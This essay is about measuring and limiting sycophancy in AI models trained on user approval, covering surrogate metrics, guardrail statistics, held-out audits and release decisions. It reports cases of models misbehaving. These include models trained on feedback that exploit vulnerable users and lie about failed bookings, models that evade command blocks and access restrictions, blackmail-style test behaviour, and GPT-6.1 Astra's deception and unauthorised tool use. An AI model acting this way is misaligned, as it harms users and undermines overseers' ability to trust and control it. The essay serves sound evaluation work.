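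They also argue that an inaccurate simulation is tolerable, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. That independence removes the reward for lying, but a model can still learn to recommend whatever the simulation overrates. If simulated restaurants nearly always succeed, training will produce an assistant that sincerely encourages people to open them. A company should therefore compare a sample of simulated outcomes with real ones, particularly for the kinds of advice that become more common during training.

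### Predicting the outcome from early signs

The surrogate index, developed by the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, takes the opposite approach. It uses real outcomes from the past to estimate those that haven't happened yet. Suppose a company has records of earlier users that include early signs $S$, such as ratings and repeat questions, facts $X$ known before the conversation, and a later outcome $Y$, such as whether the user still endorsed the advice after six months. From these it estimates

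$$h(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

which is the average later outcome for people with given early signs. In a new A/B test, it waits only a week, calculates $h$ for every user, and subtracts the average in the old model's group from the average in the new model's group. The difference is the predicted long-term effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this. The first is that nothing hidden influences both which model a user gets and the outcome, which random assignment ensures. The second, called surrogacy, is that once the early signs and background facts are known, the outcome does not depend on which model the user had. The third is that early signs predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the old records.

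Surrogacy fails when a company trains its model to improve the early signs. Suppose that 70% of past users who gave a thumbs-up still endorsed the advice six months later, compared with 40% of those who gave a thumbs-down. If a new model raises the share of thumbs-up from 60% to 75%, the index predicts that lasting endorsement will rise from 58% to 62.5%. But if the new model won its extra approval through flattery, perhaps only 55% of the users who gave it a thumbs-up will still endorse its advice six months later. Lasting endorsement would then fall to about 51%.

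An expert in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a similar case, which they call metric gaming. A company finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but the reason it predicted activity on day 60 no longer holds.

The index can also be wrong even when no one is gaming it. People with plenty of free time use a product more both this week and next year, so the records overstate how much increasing use this week will increase use next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how such hidden causes can lead to the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

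Early measures can predict long-term results well when nobody has distorted the early measures. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of 200 Netflix experiments to predict their results at 63 days. The predicted and actual results led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. However, the index identified only 65–79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. A high rate of agreement is easy to reach if most changes have no detectable effect, good or bad. The study also predicted each long-term measure from an early reading of the same measure, which is a much smaller inference than predicting from a thumbs-up whether a business will stay solvent.

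*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways of deciding which customers to target. A policy built to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better over 18 months than the company's existing practice. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue. The index is therefore a better guide than short-term revenue alone, but the company had to wait the full 18 months to confirm this.

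Sigerson and colleagues also conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. Even a few such experiments can show whether an index works, if they test the same kind of change. For approval training, the experiments must follow users of a model trained on approval. Records from models that never learned to win approval are no substitute, as with Meta's heart predictor.

### When most people don't answer

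In a long experiment that relies on surveys, most people won't reply. Suppose a company surveys 10,000 users a month after they received advice. A thousand answer, and 70% of them say the advice was good. The usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which makes the result look precise, but it doesn't account for any difference between the people who answered and the 9,000 who didn't.

But that margin covers only the luck of the draw among people who answer. The company knows that 7% of the users it contacted endorse the advice and 3% don't, and it knows nothing about the other 90%. If none of those endorse it, the true share is 7%. If all of them do, it is 97%. In general, if a share $r$ of people respond and a share $y$ of the respondents endorse the advice, the true share $\theta$ satisfies

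$$ry\;\leq\;\theta\;\leq\;ry+(1-r)$$

Writing to a million people instead of 10,000 wouldn't narrow this range, because its width depends only on the response rate. For thumbs ratings, which very few users give, the range runs from almost 0 to almost 100%.

The extremes are unlikely, but the result can still be badly misleading without them. If 14% of satisfied users answer and 6% of dissatisfied ones do, a true endorsement rate of 50% produces the figures above. A company can state how different it thinks the two response rates could be. If neither group is more than twice as likely to answer as the other, the true endorsement rate lies between 54% and 82%.

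Comparing two models doesn't remove the problem, because a model can change who answers. Suppose both models satisfy half their users. With the old model, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond, so the survey gives 50%. Users form a warmer relationship with the new model, and 14% of its satisfied users respond, compared with 6% of the rest. The survey now gives 70%, which is 20 points higher even though the same share of users is satisfied. A difference in overall response rates between the two models' users would be a warning, but equal rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people answered.

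The most effective remedy is to follow up with a small random sample of the people who didn't reply. The company might pick 300 of the 9,000, offer them a decent payment and phone them, which would be more informative than sending another 100,000 emails. If 240 respond and 40% of those endorse the advice, the estimated range for all users narrows to between 36% and 54%, with about 5 points of sampling error on either side, so the original 70% is clearly too high.

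## Can training learn to pass the checks?

Surveys that take months are too slow for most release decisions, so a company relies on tests that take days and runs them on model after model. A test that was accurate the first time can lose its value in three ways. Engineers may train the model on it, so that the model learns to pass without becoming more candid. Developers may use it to choose between candidate models, so that the winner's high score is partly due to luck. The harm may also appear only with users or in situations that the test doesn't cover.

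Training on a test can do much more damage than using it only to select a model. A March 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains why with numbers that also apply to flattery. Suppose 10 of every 100 training recipes produce a candid model, and a test passes 90% of candid models and 10% of flatterers. If a team ignores the test during training and releases the first model to pass, it has a 50% chance of releasing a candid one, because nine candid models and nine flatterers in every 100 would pass. If the team rewards the model for passing, a flatterer can learn to pass too, and the chance falls back to 10%.

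The post compares this to offering a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a sentence will probably find a French speaker, but if the sentence is on a poster beforehand, anyone with a phone can look up the translation.

Both figures are idealised. The 10% assumes that a tiny change is enough to turn a flattering model that fails into one that passes, but training against flattery may also teach the model some candour. The 50% assumes that the recipes succeed or fail independently, which a commenter on the post doubts. Developers also use each score to decide what to try next, which is a step towards training on it. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training already contains many rough measures of good behaviour, so a team must decide which to train on and which to hold out. By that standard, it was reasonable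 for OpenAI to use a sycophancy score as a reward for GPT-5, provided it kept another measure of sycophancy out of training.

### A few users who reward bad advice

Keeping a test secret doesn't help if it covers the wrong users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in a simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a small, safety-trained Llama 3 model and trained it further on ratings from simulated users. In most settings, another Llama 3 model played the user and rated replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.

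When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give them within a few rounds of training. In one therapy-style conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wondered about selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for them. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid detection. In another setting, where a booking tool always failed, the model learned to claim that it had made the booking or to discourage users from taking the trip.

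Realistically, not everyone would reward such replies, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, much like the notes a chatbot with memory might keep. The profiles of exploitable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful impulses while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The reward favoured this behaviour because treating all users the same way would have lost the approval of one group or the other.

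The model learned to target exploitable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In a variant where exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned the harmful behaviour faster, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another variant, both groups had identical opening messages, so the model had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half the users in these variants were exploitable, so the results show that a model can pick up many kinds of cue, but not that it would pick up all of them if only 2% of users were exploitable.

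### What the tests and safeguards missed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two published sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. One sycophancy test measures whether a hint such as "I think the answer is..." changes a model's accuracy on quiz questions, and the other is a feedback test like those described earlier. Training often left the scores unchanged, even when every simulated user was exploitable. When only 2% of the users were exploitable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

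This is unsurprising, because quiz questions don't come from gullible people with gambling problems. But an average over more relevant conversations could also miss the change. Suppose a model encourages harmful plans in 4% of conversations about them before training. After training, the rate is still 4% with most users but 54% with a vulnerable 2%. The overall rate rises only from 4% to 5%, within the two-point margin for the guardrail in the lunch example.

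Reading the model's reasoning might not help either. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

One of the two safeguards tested was to mix examples from standard safety datasets into the training data. This reduced the harm very little, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a team relying on those scores would have been more confident in a model that was still harmful.

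The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most overt harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but it still struggled to recognise this subtler behaviour.

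A judge could recognise overt harm when it read the trained model's replies to the kinds of conversation used in training. Outsiders can't easily run this check because they don't have those conversations, but the company does.

### Does this happen outside the simulation?

Williams and colleagues describe parts of their set-up as unrealistic, including the booking tool that always fails, and they did not train on ratings from real people. They got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. They argue that the results should be taken seriously because only a small minority of real users would need to reward harmful replies for a model to learn to give them. They also cite a study by Wen and others, which found that training on annotators' approval taught models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

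Real ratings give the idea some support. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave more thumbs-up than usual in conversations that risked distorting their judgement. There may also be enough data to learn from. Meta's heart predictor trained on about 100,000 examples with hearts, so if 2% came from vulnerable users, it had about 2,000 examples of what pleases them. But real users rate far less often and less consistently than simulated ones, and a vulnerable person may not give any usable cue.

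Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether newer models would target vulnerable people if given a reason to. They gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote an option that the model wouldn't normally recommend. Each customer message had two versions. In one, the customer might write "Money is extremely tight for me right now", and in the other that money was not an issue. If $e$ is the share of replies that use the customer's circumstances to promote the option, the targeting effect is

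$$\tau=(e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}}-e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}})-(e_{\text{goal, control}}-e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

Across the nine open models, $\tau$ was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and the models were slightly less likely to exploit customers who said they didn't understand the subject than those who said they did. Of all 15 models, 12 targeted distress or money worries. GPT-6.1 Sol was a clear exception, promoting the hidden option in at most 2.1% of replies.

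This experiment shows that many models can target vulnerable people without special training, and that a model can also avoid doing so. It doesn't show that training on approval causes targeting, because the instruction to promote an option came from the operator. A company could test for that by replacing "goal" and "no goal" in the formula with "after training" and "before training". In the example with the vulnerable 2%, $\tau$ would be 50 points, although the overall rate would rise by only one point. The test would still miss cues that nobody thought to include, such as a favourite colour, so the company should also read the replies that gained the most reward during training.

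Judges need checking on these cases too. Jiang and colleagues found that general-purpose models with no special training averaged at most 62% accuracy at separating exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk. Detectors trained for the task reached 83% when they could also read the customer's message. But they missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable, perhaps because sympathetic and manipulative replies mention the same worries.

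### The luckiest of 20 candidates

Selecting by a test causes a different problem, even if the test covers the right users and no model has trained on it. Suppose a team has 20 candidates that each flatter in exactly 5% of replies, and it tests 1,000 replies from each. The standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{1{,}000}}\approx0.69\text{ percentage points}$$

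On average, the best of 20 equally good candidates looks about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. The winner will appear to flatter in about 3.7% of replies, and the team will think it has cut flattery by a quarter. The overestimate is about 1.2 standard errors with five candidates and about 2.5 with 100. A hard prompt tends to be hard for every candidate, so using the same prompts for all of them reduces the role of luck but doesn't eliminate it.

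Selection is still useful when the candidates really differ. If their true rates vary by about as much as the chance errors do, the top scorer of 20 will look 1.8 points better than average but will actually be about 0.9 points better, so the team will overestimate the improvement. Testing the winner on 1,000 new replies gives an unbiased estimate. If the team instead retests the top three and chooses again, it will need another new set to measure the final choice.

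Guardrails have the same weakness when a team keeps submitting new candidates. Suppose the current model's flattery rate is 5% and the margin is two points, so a candidate passes if it scores 7% or less. A model whose true rate is 8% has about a 12% chance of passing a test of 1,000 replies. If the team submits ten equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 73%.

A judge can also look better than it is for this reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes adjusting a judge's prompt until the judge agreed with people 80% of the time on a subset of 15 software projects. With the same prompt, the judge agreed with people only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

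### Reusing a locked test set

New prompts are the simplest remedy, but some test sets, such as clinician-written cases, are too expensive to replace often. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to reuse the same test set many times.

A simulation showed how badly ordinary reuse of a holdout set can go wrong. It used 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. Half the records formed the holdout set. A simulated analyst chose attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could truly do better than 50% on random labels.

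Under their method, called Thresholdout, the analyst can't see the holdout set and must send questions to a program that can. Applied to flattery, it would work as follows:

1. The team measures a candidate's flattery rate on its development prompts, and the program measures the rate on the locked prompts.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the development rate. The team learns only that its figure holds up.
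3. If they differ by more, the program returns the locked rate with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In the random-label experiment, this prevented the false 63%. In theory, the number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than roughly its square. But the constants are enormous. For $m$ questions, a budget of $B$, an accuracy of $\tau$ and a failure probability of $\beta$, the simpler of the two guarantees requires about

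$$n\geq\frac{1{,}536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

locked prompts. For 100 questions, two-point accuracy, 95% confidence and a budget of one, that is about 35 million. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment, which worked well with 10,000 holdout records but had no such guarantee.

Those settings included a threshold of four percentage points, which is too coarse for flattery because the program would usually confirm a development rate of 4% when the locked rate was 7%. The guarantee also assumes that the locked prompts are independent samples from the population of interest, but real conversations change over time. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that can test a wider range of hypotheses, but a locked set of old conversations would still become outdated.

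Thresholdout also can't detect flattery that the judge misses, because the same judge labels both sets. A company with new conversations every day is better off drawing fresh prompts for each finalist and having people label some of the replies. Thresholdout is more useful for limiting what developers learn from the expensive sets.

### Training on near copies of a test

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested Claude on fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing someone. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the test, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced this only to 15%. When the researchers revised the replies so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger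 version of the dataset reduced it to about 1%.

They got the same improvement on the blackmail-style test with a very different dataset, only 1/28 as large, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and Claude advised them. The model trained on this advice did better than the other on a broader automated assessment. The researchers warn that training on near copies of a test can hide bad behaviour without reducing it much elsewhere.

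The same can happen when training and testing share a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the reply's real quality, the effect of the judge's biases and random noise. If the test uses the training judge, any growth in the effect of that judge's biases will look like progress.

A second judge can expose this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading replies every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger one from another model family. The warning sign is a gap between their scores that grows during training, since a judge that always scores two points too high would produce a constant gap.

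A better judge isn't enough if its checklist is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case in which judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. For example, a checklist for relationship advice might reward mentioning the partner's point of view, which a model could do in one sentence before agreeing with everything the user said.

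### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows a company turning an audit into training data. The researchers found about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships came up much more often than spirituality and accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic conversations, so Anthropic concentrated on them.

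Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of other conversations. Users pushed back most often about relationships, for example by criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic wrote synthetic scenarios based on these patterns. During training, Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and another instance of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

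Anthropic then tested Opus 4.7 by prefilling it with real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Its sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell across personal guidance as a whole. The table shows how independent the test was of the training.

| | Training | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Synthetic | Real, shared through the feedback button |
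| Subject | Relationships | All personal guidance |
| Grader | Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Who designed it | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The real conversations and the wider range of subjects are good evidence that the model learned more than how to answer the synthetic scenarios. The graders are the weak point, because if Claude models tend to fail to detect a certain kind of tactful agreement, training could have encouraged it and the stress test would have missed it. Staff checked only a small share of the grades by hand, using conversations that users had allowed them to read.

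The choice of conversations may also have favoured the new model if some of them were Opus 4.6's own failures. A prefilled test measures only recovery, so the result doesn't mean that the 25% rate in ordinary relationship chats fell to 12.5%.

Anthropic acknowledges that many things change between models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Training a second version of Opus 4.7 without the synthetic scenarios would show how much they contributed. Repeating the original survey on Opus 4.7's live conversations, with the same classifier, would show whether sycophancy fell in ordinary use. People could test the classifier by labeling a random sample of replies from both models without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include replies to users who were right to push back.

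### Keeping an audit independent

Graders are the easiest thing to keep separate between training and audits. Developers can use one judge for training and everyday comparisons, while auditors use a judge from another model family and some human graders. A few of the human graders should assess replies without a checklist, in case the checklist leaves something out.

Audit questions need to differ from training scenarios in more than wording. If both come from the same template, the model can learn the template. OpenAI took a more convincing approach when it tested whether adversarial prompts could trick GPT-6 Astra into giving harmful help. Two kinds of attacking model wrote the prompts, and half the prompts came from a kind that had contributed nothing to the training data. A company could do the same for flattery by having one group write the training cases and another group, who haven't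 seen them, write the audit.

The auditors should also work outside the team whose model they are judging and limit what they tell that team. Dwork and colleagues show that if the answers a team receives contain $k$ bits of information, the chance of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most $2^k$. Ten pass-or-fail answers contain ten bits, so a one-in-a-million chance could rise to at most about one in a thousand. A spreadsheet of every failed prompt contains far more information, enough for developers to train on the test.

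Developers need examples to fix a fault, so the auditors can give them a batch of failures and permanently retire those prompts from the audit. Developers can still use the retired prompts for training and to check that an old fault hasn't returned. Before switching to a new set of prompts, the auditors should run both sets on the same model, so that nobody mistakes an easier set for an improvement in the model.

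Tests written after training are the most clearly separate from it, because nobody can have trained the model on them. OpenAI built several of Astra's alignment tests this way. One measured whether the model would try to get round a second model's block on a risky command. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, the model met a warning or an access restriction while doing office work. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs, and Astra still did so in 19%.

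A test stays held out for only one model, because developers will know about it when they train the next. The test writers may also share the developers' assumptions about what can go wrong, and the model may still recognise that it is being tested. For a sycophancy audit, a company could wait until training ends, then ask people such as driving instructors, probate solicitors and caterers to write requests based on bad plans they have seen and some good plans that looked foolish.

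## When should these measurements stop a release?

An audit affects a release only if somebody has decided which results are bad enough to stop it. A common rule is to launch unless there is a statistically significant worsening. A test with little data will rarely find one, so this rule favours the teams that collect the least evidence.

### Showing that a change is harmless

Suppose that 5% of the current model's replies are sycophantic, and a team compares 1,000 of them with 1,000 from a candidate. The standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so a rise counts as significant only if it exceeds about 1.6 points. If the candidate's true rate is one point higher, the team will find no significant rise three times out of four.

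A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the candidate is worse by at least a margin $\delta$, and passes the candidate only if the data make that implausible. With measured rates $\hat p_{\text{new}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{old}}$, the condition is

$$\hat p_{\text{new}}-\hat p_{\text{old}}+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}<\delta$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. The lunch example's guardrail compared the two rates directly, and this version adds an allowance for chance. The factor 1.645 makes it a one-sided 5% test, so a candidate that is worse by exactly the margin passes only 5% of the time.

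The team also wants harmless candidates to pass. For a candidate no worse than the current model to have an 80% chance (the test's power), each version needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

independent replies. With $p=5\%$ and a margin of half a percentage point, that is about 23,500. At that size, if the current model flatters in 1,175 replies, the candidate passes with up to about 1,214.

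The table gives the chance that a candidate passes under each rule, using the half-point margin for the non-inferiority tests.

| True rise in flattery | No significant harm, 1,000 replies | Non-inferiority, 1,000 replies | Non-inferiority, 23,500 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 13% | 80% |
| 0.5 points | 87% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 point | 75% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

With too little data, the non-inferiority test blocks nearly everything, which gives the team a reason to collect more.

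In practice, a test usually needs more than 23,500 replies per version. Replies from the same user resemble one another, and the mild clustering used in the discussion of Meta's test would raise the number to nearly 28,000. Using an automatic judge raises it further. If the judge catches 80% of flattery and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies, a half-point rise in flattery adds less than 0.4 points to the flagged rate, and false alarms add noise. The test then needs about 70,000 replies per version, and it is valid only if the judge makes the same errors on both models. Human reviewers could replace the judge, but they would need 2,350 hours to read 47,000 replies at three minutes each.

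Replays can reduce the sample needed, because both models can answer the same messages. If their results on the same message have a correlation of 0.5, the team needs only half as many messages. The team can also choose a wider margin. A margin of one point needs about 5,900 replies per version, and reporting that margin is more honest than claiming half a point on the same data.

Increases in rare faults are much harder to rule out. GPT-5.4's flagged rate for encouraging emotional reliance is 32 per 100,000 replies. Ruling out a 10% increase in that rate would take nearly four million replies per version.

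### Passing several guardrails at once

A release usually has to pass several guardrails, and each one adds a chance that a harmless candidate will fail. If five independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless candidate passes all five $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the time. With ten, it passes them all less than 11% of the time.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain how the music service Spotify handles this. Spotify's rule is to ship a change only if:

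1. at least one success metric, which the change is meant to improve, is significantly better;
2. every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test;
3. no success, guardrail or other monitored metric is significantly worse;
4. no check on the experiment itself fails, such as the check that users were split between the versions in the intended proportions.

In one Spotify example, a change is meant to increase the time people spend listening to music. Podcast listening is the guardrail, in case the extra music replaces podcasts. Spotify also monitors app crashes.

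Schultzberg and colleagues prove that guardrail tests don't need to be stricter when there are several of them, although many statisticians would make them so. A harmful change has to pass every guardrail, including the one for the measure it harms, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing that one. Tests of success metrics do need to be stricter, because any one success metric can justify a launch and each gives a change another chance to pass by luck.

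Guardrails need more power instead. If a team accepts a probability $\beta$ of blocking a good change and has $G$ guardrails, it should design each test to fail a good change with a probability of only

$$\frac{\beta}{G+1}$$

where the extra one is for the success metrics. With five guardrails and $\beta=20\%$, each test needs about 97% power. In the flattery example, that means about 46,000 replies per version instead of 23,500, or 49,000 after allowing for false alarms in the third and fourth conditions. Real guardrails tend to overlap, so the true chance of passing them all is usually better than these figures suggest.

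The third condition is needed because a change can pass a non-inferiority test and still be significantly worse. For example, a measured rise of 0.2 points is well inside the half-point margin, but with 200,000 replies per version it is far too large to be due to chance, so Spotify's rule would block the change.

The success metric is the weak part of this rule when a model is trained on user approval. Spotify lets teams choose their own, and a chatbot team could choose thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will probably meet the first condition, and the second condition covers only what the team thought to measure. The April 2025 update could have passed a rule like this. A better success metric would be one that training did not target, such as experts' ratings of the model's advice.

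### Keeping the reference fixed

Each new model normally becomes the baseline for the next. If ten launches in a row each raise the flattery rate by the allowed half a percentage point, the rate rises from 5% to 10% without any launch breaking the rule.

With 23,500 replies per version, ten such launches are very unlikely, because a candidate with a half-point rise passes only 5% of the time. But a candidate that is 0.1 points worse passes 63% of the time. Spotify's third condition would not stop it, because no rise small enough to pass the non-inferiority test would be significant at that sample size. More data makes small rises easier to detect under that condition, but it also makes candidates with real harm within the margin more likely to pass the non-inferiority test. With a million replies per version, a candidate that is 0.4 points worse passes that test about 94% of the time, and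 ten launches of that size would raise flattery to 9%.

The remedy is to compare every candidate with a fixed older model as well as with the current one. After four launches that each made the metric 0.1 points worse, a fifth candidate that adds another 0.1 is half a point worse than this reference, so it has a 5% chance of passing. The team then has to reverse some of that decline before it can launch anything else. It can replace the reference later, but only with a better model.

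The company must retest the old model each time, on current messages and with the current judge, because a change in either could look like a change in the model.

A fixed reference model may itself be too flattering. If OpenAI had chosen the version it restored in April 2025, which some observers also found sycophantic, later models could have flattered users just as much and still passed. An absolute limit avoids this because it doesn't depend on earlier models. For example, the company might require the upper end of the confidence interval for the flattery rate to stay below 6%. With 23,500 replies, the measured rate would have to be below about 5.8%.

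Absolute limits depend more on human labels than comparisons between models do, because an automated judge that misses the same share of flattery in both models can still rank them correctly but will understate how often each one flatters. For the most serious faults, the limit should be close to zero, and verifying that a model meets it takes a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 replies and find no instance of it.

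### Releasing in stages

A staged rollout gives the new model to a small share of users first and expands only if the results stay good. OpenAI's April 2025 update reached everyone in two days. Even 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been about five million people, enough to supply 23,500 replies almost at once. Staying at 1% longer would still have given slow problems time to appear.

With illustrative numbers, a plan might be:

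- Give the model to a random 1% of users for a week, and expand only if every guardrail passes against both the current model and the fixed reference.
- Give it to 10% for a month, and expand only if follow-up surveys show that users are no more likely to regret acting on its advice.
- Give it to everyone, but keep the old model ready to restore.

The team also needs to write down its rollback triggers in advance. Checking the results every day increases the risk of a false alarm. A standard two-sided 5% test, applied at ten evenly spaced points in an experiment, raises a false alarm about 19% of the time when nothing has changed. In their simulations, Schultzberg and colleagues monitor results with group sequential tests, which keep the overall false alarm rate at the intended level by setting a stricter threshold at each check.

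Expansion and rollback need different standards of evidence. The model should reach more users only after the data show that it is acceptable, and should be rolled back if the data show that it is harmful. If the data show neither, the team should hold it at its current stage and collect more. Without this option, managers tend to treat an unclear result as permission to continue, because rolling back is disruptive. OpenAI needed a day to restore the old GPT-4o, so teams have good reason to practise rollbacks.

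The choice of early users matters too. OpenAI's staff now use new models for real work before the public does, and the company reviews the resulting alerts. This is a good way to find an agent that exceeds its permissions, but staff using a model for work will rarely ask it for advice about their marriages. Volunteers are often enthusiasts, so they may not be typical users. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. That may limit security risks, but selected customers aren't comparable with everyone else. Only randomly assigning users to the old or new model can show whether the new one flatters people more than the old one would have.

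### Weighing an objection that has no number

The unease that managers overruled in April 2025 came from hands-on testing, which OpenAI describes as partly a matter of "judgment and taste". A statistical rule can't account for taste, but a team can still estimate how much weight to give a tester's unease.

An earlier example supposed that 10 of every 100 candidates have a serious fault and that testers feel uneasy about 90% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. One uneasy tester therefore triples the odds of a fault from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. If a second tester independently feels uneasy, the odds triple again and the probability rises to 50%. A third raises it to 75%. Real testers are not fully independent, since a strange but harmless model may unsettle all of them, so the true probabilities for two or three testers would be lower. Testers should at least write down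 their impressions before discussing them.

If testers suspect that a model flatters users, good A/B results should do little to offset their concern. Suppose sound and flattering models both win their A/B tests on thumbs-up 80% of the time. A win is then no evidence either way, and the probability that the model is flattering stays the same as it was after the testers' reports.

One workable rule lets any tester pause a launch for three days by providing examples of what seems wrong. Somebody outside the launch team then turns the complaint into a test. If a tester writes "it agrees too quickly", the investigator could collect 200 messages in which users propose something doubtful and ask graders to compare the two models' replies without knowing which is which. In the example, testers would pause 36 of every 100 candidates, including nine of the ten faulty models, for an average delay of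 about one day per candidate. If the test finds nothing and the tester still objects, a named executive should decide and record the reasons.

### Who can say no?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, divides authority among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A safety and security committee of the board oversees the decisions, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. So the advisers can't block a launch themselves. The people who can overrule them also run the business, and the board can intervene only if it learns of the problem in time.

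OpenAI rates models under this framework for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A flattering model with no new dangerous abilities wouldn't cross any of the framework's thresholds, so the authority to block it has to come from the ordinary launch process, which OpenAI promised in May 2025 to tighten.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI will now block a model for its behaviour. On 28 September 2026, the company said it was holding back the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1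 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, adds that it used outside tools and services in ways nobody had approved.

The decision shows only a limited amount about approval-trained models, because the reported faults were deception and exceeding authorised scope, not flattery. An agent that misuses a customer's accounts and misreports what it did is hard to sell as well as dangerous, whereas a flattering assistant may be popular, which would give the company a reason to release it. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution that week. It had recently paused training of its most advanced models after its agents accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President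 Trump the next day.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This decline in honesty may have been smaller or less serious than GPT-6.1's, but without published margins, outsiders can't check that or tell exactly what threshold OpenAI used.

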